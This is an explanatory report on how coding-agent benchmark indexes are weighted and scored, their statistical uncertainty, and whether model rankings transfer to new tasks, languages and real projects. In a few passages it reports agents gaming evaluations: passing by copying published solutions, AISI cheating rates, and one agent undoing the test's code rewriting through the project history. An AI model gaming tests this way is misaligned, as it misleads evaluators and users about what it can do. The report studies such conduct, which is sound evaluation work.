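Each agent attempts every task three times. Because the benchmarks have equal weight, one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task. An evaluator could just as reasonably give every task the same weight. With invented scores for two models, the choice decides which one leads:

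| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to projects (132 tasks) | 64% | 58% |
| Command line (66 tasks) | 46% | 58% |
| Questions about code (124 tasks) | 58% | 55% |
| Average with equal weight per benchmark | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| Average with equal weight per task | 58.0% | 56.8% |

If the other two benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, A leads when command-line work is weighted below 27%, and B leads above that. Publishing this crossover point would show readers how much the order depends on the weights. A firm that rarely uses the command line could then choose A even if the official index ranks B first.

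When generalized to similar tasks, the average of an index built like this one also has a standard error of up to 2.9 points with one attempt per task, and somewhat less with three. About half of the variance comes from Terminal-Bench, because it has the fewest tasks. The one-point leads in the table are well within this error.

The scoring method can affect a ranking as much as the weights do. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis stopped giving partial credit on SWE-Atlas-QnA and began requiring an answer to meet every criterion, of which each question has about ten. Suppose one agent meets each criterion 95% of the time and another 90%, independently. With partial credit they score 95% and 90%. If an answer must meet all ten criteria, they score 60% and 35%. The gap grows from 5 points to 25, so this benchmark has five times as much influence on their order, although its official weight is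 still a third.

FrontierCode-AA scores reflect a similar choice, because they combine how often an agent's work is acceptable with how good that work is. An attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check, and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, depending on the less important checks. An average of 60% could come from an agent that does perfect work on 60% of attempts and fails the rest, or from one that scores 75% on 80% of attempts and fails the rest. The index treats the two agents as equal, but a user who needs dependable results would probably prefer the second.

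Some composites rescale each benchmark so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. The order of two models can then depend on a third. Suppose model A scores 80 and 40 on two benchmarks, B scores 70 and 45, and C scores 60 and 40. After rescaling, A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.75. If a very weak model with scores of 60 and 0 is added, A's average rises to 0.94 and B's stays at 0.75, so A overtakes B even though neither model's results changed.

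Public standards bodies haven't settled these questions either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a composite index, CoRIx. It still plans to work on how to weight the indicators and how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final score.

### When an index changes its parts

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its selection of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE. A month later, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because of faulty tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that DeepSWE gives agents shorter instructions and that its solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 on the index.

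The version history lists no other change at that step. Since each benchmark makes up a third of the index, an 11-point rise means the configuration scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the tasks DeepSWE replaced. This fits GPT-5.5's unusually low score on SWE-bench Pro. A reader who compared only the two index scores might have attributed the rise to a large improvement in the agent rather than to the new benchmark. A configuration with equal scores on the old and new tasks would have lost 11 points relative to Codex without getting any worse.

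The index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. FrontierCode has since replaced DeepSWE, the Terminal-Bench tasks are new, and a different model now judges the answers about code. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises readers to compare scores only within the current set of benchmarks. An evaluator could separate changes in the agents from changes in the index by running the same few configurations on two versions and publishing the scores side by side.

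### Safety as an average or a minimum

A safety score averaged into a composite has very little influence when violations are rare. Suppose an index gives 80% of its weight to the pass rate and 20% to the share of runs without a serious violation. Configuration A has a serious violation in 1% of runs and B in 0.1%, so their safety scores are 99 and 99.9. B's violation rate is a tenth of A's, but this adds only 0.18 points to B's index score, which A can offset with a pass rate 0.23 points higher.

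A minimum, like the hard constraint Rabanser and colleagues propose, rules out this trade. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and the test has to be large enough to enforce it. A hundred runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 3%, so they can't show that a configuration meets a limit of 1%. The evaluator needs a separate label for configurations when the test can't establish whether they meet the limit.

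On FrontierCode-AA and Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis gives the minimum score, zero, to any attempt that passes by cheating, such as by copying a published solution. This removes the reward for cheating but penalizes it no more than an ordinary failure. Similarly, a patch that destroyed a database would score zero, the same as one that did nothing.

The firm also publishes the share of attempts that would have passed if they hadn't cheated. This share will be low for an agent that often tries to cheat but rarely succeeds, because it excludes cheating on failed attempts. AISI's cheating rates include failed attempts, so they are more useful for judging how often a model ignores its limits.

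A ranking for unattended work could exclude configurations that fall below the safety minimum, then order the rest by pass^k. It should still list the number and severity of each one's violations, because a firm with more at stake may want a stricter limit.

### Reporting standards

Ganhotra wants every published score, and every score from a company's private benchmark, to come with an audit trail that includes a statement of how much uncertainty remains. In his example, an engineering director reorganises a team around a model because it scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, without knowing that some of the tests had hidden requirements. With an audit trail, the director would have known about tests like the one that required an unmentioned function name. The director could have used it to spot a ranking produced by noise only if it also included confidence intervals or rank intervals.

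In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on choosing a benchmark to fit a stated objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and applies to both language models and agents.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its guide leaves agents to other documents, though it notes that many of the practices apply to them too. Several would have caught problems with the studies and rankings above:

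- Evaluators should inspect test items by hand and measure separate abilities separately. This could have caught the mistake in Shaw's first version, which treated requests for insecure settings as tests of what models do by default.
- When evaluators refine their procedure, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Applied to the June 2026 index, this would have shown how much of Codex's rise came from DeepSWE.
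- They should check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample. Repeating the check after a change of judge would help show whether the new judge had moved the scores.
- They should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. The rules for generating answers can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, so a ranking has to state which approach it used.

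A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends that evaluators state which of two quantities they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy covers only the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy also covers similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode results, GPT-4.1's standard error is more than four times as large for similar problems as for the problems used, so stating the quantity would have told readers which standard error to apply.

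The report also recommends a type of hierarchical model that estimates all the systems and questions together. In its simplest form,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Every system's results help to estimate how difficult each question is. In the example with refusals, the model would learn from B's results that the 20 skipped tasks were hard, and A would gain less from skipping them.

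NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which was a coding benchmark. When the approach's assumptions held, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals. It could also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but their answers to each question were more consistent on the set about reading tables than on the set about logical fallacies, a difference in reliability that a leaderboard of averages would not show.

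Difficulty estimates can also help auditors find suspicious tasks. A task that strong systems fail while weak ones pass deserves a closer look. A task that every system fails could be very hard or broken, and someone has to read it to tell which.

Evaluators can also treat the systems' abilities as draws from a common distribution, which pulls extreme scores toward the average. If true scores and noise both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a system that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average. For the ten identical configurations, the spread in scores would be about what noise alone would produce, so this method would usually give them nearly equal estimates.

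The simple formula assumes that one number describes a system's ability on every task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led HY4-Preview under one scaffold and trailed it under another, which a single ability score for each model can't represent. The evaluator can add a term for each combination of model and scaffold, but estimating it requires repeated runs of every combination.

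## Whether rankings hold beyond the tasks tested

A benchmark ranking is useful only if it also holds for the work a user has in mind. That work can differ from the benchmark in several ways, listed here roughly from the smallest step to the largest:

- The task is the same, but the request or the surrounding code looks different.
- The tasks are new but of the same kind.
- The programming language or the kind of work is different.
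- The code goes into a real project, where people decide whether to accept it.

Scores can fall on new tasks without changing the ranking, since every model may lose about as much. Some studies find that scores fall and conclude that rankings can't be trusted, so it helps to check whether a study measured changes in the ranking or only in the scores.

### What a correlation between benchmarks means

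Researchers usually compare two orders of the same models with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

Noise lowers the correlation. In this context, a benchmark's "reliability" is the share of the variation between models' scores that is real. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the reliability is 9/(9 + 2.25), or 0.8. For two benchmarks,

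observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.67. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks.) Benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing can therefore appear to disagree quite a lot. *BenchBrowser* (2026) deals with this by also comparing the ranking on a full benchmark with the ranking on part of it, which shows how much disagreement to expect from the choice of examples alone.

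Reliability also depends on which models a study includes. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 3, the reliability would be 0.99. Studies of models that vary widely in ability, like the LeetCode study, therefore tend to produce high correlations even if the leading models change order.

The following table shows how often a lead on one benchmark would hold on another, if scores on both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points:

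| Lead on the first benchmark | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 55% | 61% |
| 5 points | 64% | 77% |
| 10 points | 76% | 93% |
| 20 points | 92% | over 99% |

### The same task in altered code

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code that agents had to repair, keeping its behavior the same. They swapped the branches of conditions, renamed variables and inserted code that never runs. Some of the inserted code was a decoy containing a word from the issue, so it would turn up when the agent searched for that word. The rewriting typically affected about 7% of the lines.

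The team tested four models, each in two scaffolds, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. For each of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, they ran every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Using a new version for every run is more efficient than repeating a few versions, for the same reason that adding tasks is usually better than adding runs per task.

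The pass rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, by at most 6.7 points. Six of these drops were too large for run-to-run variation to explain easily. On single tasks, only 14 of 432 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone could produce up to about 22, so these 14 don't show that particular tasks are fragile. With 20 runs on each side of a comparison, the test could detect only differences of about 25 points or more on a single task.

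Cost rose more consistently. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, it rose by between 4.0% and 22.9% in all eight combinations. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by between 8.8% and 12.6% in the OpenCode scaffold and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent.

Mahmud and colleagues emphasise that the models' robustness ranking changes with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. The researchers conclude that benchmark rankings don't transfer to real use.

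That conclusion goes too far, because it rests on the order of losses, not of pass rates. The losses differ by only a few points, and each probably has a standard error of more than a point, so some of the changes in order are due to chance. Losses this small would rarely reverse a clear lead in pass rate. Averaged over the four models, for example, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by 89.1% to 81.2% on the original SWE-bench Verified tasks and by 87.7% to 79.3% on the rewritten ones. On SWE-bench Pro, however, OpenCode led by 79.3% to 76.4%.

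The rewritten code is also somewhat artificial. In one run, MiniMax found the rewriting in the project's history and undid it before fixing the bug.

When Gao and colleagues altered programs, scores fell further, by 14.1% on average, but the order of the models again barely changed. Applying each model's average fall to its original score produces an order with a rank correlation of 0.96 with the old one, and none of the 16 models moves more than two places. The seven reasoning models lost 4.6% on average and the other nine lost 21.5%. All seven were already ahead of the other nine, so the changes widened the gap between the groups.

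### New tasks of the same kind

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested whether a ranking holds on new tasks by comparing Kimi K2.7 Code, an open mixture-of-experts model, with a version they had trained further. They trained it on 1,700 programming tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The reward was the share of new tests passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

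The team checked that none of the training tasks overlapped with six outside benchmarks, then compared the two versions on all six:

| | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

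The trained version leads on every benchmark, including four that came out after the team collected the training tasks. It also leads in two scaffolds not used in training. The improvement is significant when the researchers pool all the results (p < 0.001) or only those from the three independent sets of tasks released later (p = 0.004).

Results on individual benchmarks are much less certain because the team ran each benchmark only once. On SWE-Marathon, the number of tasks solved rose from one to five, which is too small a gain to be significant in McNemar's test. Two of the "before" scores come from other organisations' published runs. On DeepSWE, the original model solved 30 tasks in the team's own run, while its published score corresponds to 35, a difference of 4.5 points in the same scaffold. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest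 in showing that they help.

The order therefore held on new tasks, but the lead ranged from 5 to 20 points. This comparison was also easier than the one most buyers face, because two versions of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, while models from different companies may be good at different things.

A lead can also shrink on new data of the same kind. In the flight-delay study, the gaps between configurations fell by more than three quarters on flights from a later year.

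### Other programming languages

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, gave 24 open models the same contest problems in twelve programming languages. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which normally asks for solutions in Python. The team averaged ten runs per model in each language and used problems published between February and May 2025. Five of the models show the range of results:

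| | Python | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 40.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 36.6% | 35.3% | 34.3% |

Across all 24 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.89 between Python and Java, but only 0.62 between Python and Rust. Much of the disagreement comes from two sibling models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron, which rank fourth and joint ninth in Python but are among the last three in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues say that neither was explicitly trained in several languages. Without these two models, the correlation with Python rises to 0.96 for Java and 0.85 for Rust.

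The order at the top also changes with the language. Qwen3-235B-Thinking leads GPT-OSS-120B in six of the twelve languages, including Python, Java and C++, and trails it in the other six, including Go, Rust and JavaScript. In Rust it trails by 23 points, far more than the variation between runs.

A Python ranking is a fairly good guide to how models will rank in Java but a risky one for Rust, especially for models with narrow training. The study tested short contest problems, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds when agents repair large projects. Some failures may come from mistakes in reading the input or formatting the output, which matter less in ordinary work.

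### Other kinds of work

Model rankings change more when the kind of work changes. Gao and colleagues scored 26 models on seven kinds of work. The rank correlation between writing code and translating it between Python and Java was 0.72, but the correlation between writing code and detecting security vulnerabilities was only 0.11. With 26 models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from weakly negative to moderately positive. LLaMA-3.3-70B came second to last at writing code but third at detecting vulnerabilities, while o3-mini came second at writing code but 23rd at detecting vulnerabilities.

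Part of this disagreement is probably noise. Many of the detection scores lie between 50% and 56%, which would be close to guessing if half of the test programs were vulnerable. GPT-5 came first in four of the seven kinds of work and last in code review, but GPT-4o, which judged the code reviews, scored all 26 models within 5 points of each other. Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked anywhere from third to 18th depending on the wording of the prompt.

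The position paper *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) gives the example of two Qwen models. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench but does substantially worse at completing unfinished code. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, which is fair for a single pair. The pair may also be unusual, because the older model specialises in code.

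*Before They Can Solve* (2026) examined whether short code tests on ten models at an early stage of training predicted how well the finished versions worked as agents. The correlations varied widely from test to test. Two tests, CRUXEval-O and RepoBench, did predict agent performance, but a developer could not have known in advance which ones to trust. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so chance probably explains some of the variation.

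Even two benchmarks for the same kind of work can rank systems differently because they use different scoring rules. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test how well agents make programs faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight systems that appear on both and found a rank correlation of 0.45. GSO counts a result only if it reaches the level of a reference solution, while SWE-fficiency combines results with a harmonic average. Rescoring the existing SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule raised the correlation to 0.76.

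However, rescoring the GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule lowered the correlation to 0.24. With only eight systems, estimates this far apart are weak evidence about the benchmarks in general, but they show that scoring alone can cause part of a disagreement.

### How far one general ability explains the scores

If coding scores mostly reflected one general ability, a ranking on any good benchmark would hold almost everywhere. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, grouped by what each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark, which suggests that the capability benchmarks measure much the same thing.

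The study covers single questions and answers, so it doesn't test coding agents. It also found that results from benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than results from benchmarks that test the same ability. Some of what looks like general ability may therefore be skill with a format.

*DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages on six categories of coding task, and the rank correlations between categories ranged from 0.16 to 0.74. In a principal component analysis of the published correlations, a single common factor accounts for about 54% of the variation. This factor is the weighted average that best follows all the categories together.

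That would allow model rankings to change considerably from one task to another, but the 54% is only a rough figure. The paper treats each model in each language as a separate case, so the common factor partly reflects that some languages are harder for every model. Noise in the scores lowers the percentage. The paper also warns against reading its correlations as a model of underlying abilities.

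A better analysis would score many agents on many agentic benchmarks, using the same scaffold throughout and repeating runs to separate noise from real differences in ranking. No study appears to have done this for coding agents.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

A project's maintainers may not want a patch even if it passes every test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

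They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the share of patches that passed the tests, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human patches, and the true acceptance rate for human fixes could be from about 54% to 80%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure would be 50% with METR's baseline, 63% with the low end of that range and 43% with the high end. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers still clearly accept fewer patches than pass the tests, with a gap of 35 points before any adjustment.

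The models' order changed less than their scores, but it did change among models with similar results. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more patches from Opus 4 than from Sonnet. Most of Opus 4's extra passing patches had code quality problems, such as ignoring the project's standards. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, but METR found it substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

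METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after a review, and instructions about code quality might have helped. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and newer models may do better. METR says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

### Developers who lost access to a model

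In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied what happened when developers had to change models. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured how the first group's results changed when they lost and regained access to Fable 5, then subtracted the second group's change over the same period. This removes the effects of anything that affected all developers at once, as well as lasting differences between individuals.

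Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also examined five upgrades to newer Claude models, where the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Upgrading raised merged pull requests per week by 2.4%, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

The merge rate left little room for improvement because the Fable 5 users already had 93% of their pull requests merged before the model came out. A model that prevented a third of the failures would have raised this by only about 2 points, well within the interval. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mainly shows that the author was satisfied, whereas METR's maintainers were judging strangers' code.

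The developers also used Fable 5 for only 27% of their pull requests after access returned, so the average across all their work understates any effect. For the pull requests where they used it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

The study gives good evidence that an 11-point lead on SWE-bench Pro didn't produce a large, visible increase in finished work. It can't show whether the higher-scoring model wrote better code or saved its users time on each change. Hua did find that the share of pull requests with a failed automated check changed by only 0.3 points after an upgrade (−1.4 to +2.0). Developers may also give a stronger model harder work, which would hide an improvement.

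### Whether reliability and safety orders transfer

Most of this evidence concerns pass rates. No study appears to have tested whether models ranked by pass^5 on one coding benchmark keep the same order on another. Zhou and colleagues measured pass^5 on only one set of problems. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark once, so their results can't show whether the trained model also became more consistent.

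There is a little more evidence on safety, and most of it suggests that rankings don't hold from one test to another. Desai and colleagues included 39 safety benchmarks in their study and found that those meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. The rankings from one social bias benchmark were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so a high "safety" score on it may partly reflect capability. In coding, AISI's and OpenAI's tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders for misbehaviour.

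Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, measured how often three open models wrote code that a scanner flagged as vulnerable. They used 150 requests in each language and then 4,320 edited versions, each with one phrase or clause removed:

| | Java, original | Java, edited | Python, original | Python, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.1% | 10.1% | 40.7% | 45.5% |
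| Phi-4 | 9.2% | 8.4% | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Athene-V2 | 5.5% | 9.6% | 37.3% | 39.1% |

Athene-V2 looks safest in Python with both the original and the edited requests. In Java, it looks safest with the original requests, but Phi-4 looks safest with the edited ones. The Java gap on the original requests is only 7 flagged programs against 11, so neither Java ranking is firm. In C, the scanner flagged one or two of each model's programs on the original requests, too few to rank the models.

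In these results, rates depend far more on the programming language than on the model. Comparing one model's Java rate with another's Python rate would therefore show almost nothing about the models. The difference between languages may also come partly from the scanner, which uses separate rules for each language.

Chance alone should also make rankings based on rare failures transfer less well than rankings based on pass rates. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 1% of runs and another in 2%, and each is run 500 times on each of two benchmarks. Each benchmark would show the right order about 88% of the time, so both would show it only about 77% of the time, even though the true order is the same on both.

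### The case for and against relying on the order

Benchmarks do predict how models will rank on new work when the gap between them is large and the work is similar to what was tested. Rewriting the code hardly changed the order, the trained Kimi model led on all six benchmarks, and most models that did well in Python did well in Java. A reader with no other evidence should still prefer a model that leads by 20 points. *Before They Can Solve* similarly argues that even its weak predictors are better than nothing for a developer without better data.

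The main objection is that few buyers face such a choice, since they usually compare a handful of leading models a few points apart. At a correlation of 0.7, a 2-point lead predicts which model will do better on other tasks only slightly more often than chance. Developers also train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, which can raise scores on those benchmarks more than it improves other work. Published correlations come mostly from wide mixtures of models, so they probably overstate how well the order holds among models with similar scores.

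A firm can run its own trial, but a small trial has limits too. With 50 tasks and pass rates around 60%, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 7 points. A trial of that size can identify a model whose performance collapses in the firm's programming language, as OpenReasoning-Nemotron's did in Rust, but it can't separate two close leaders.
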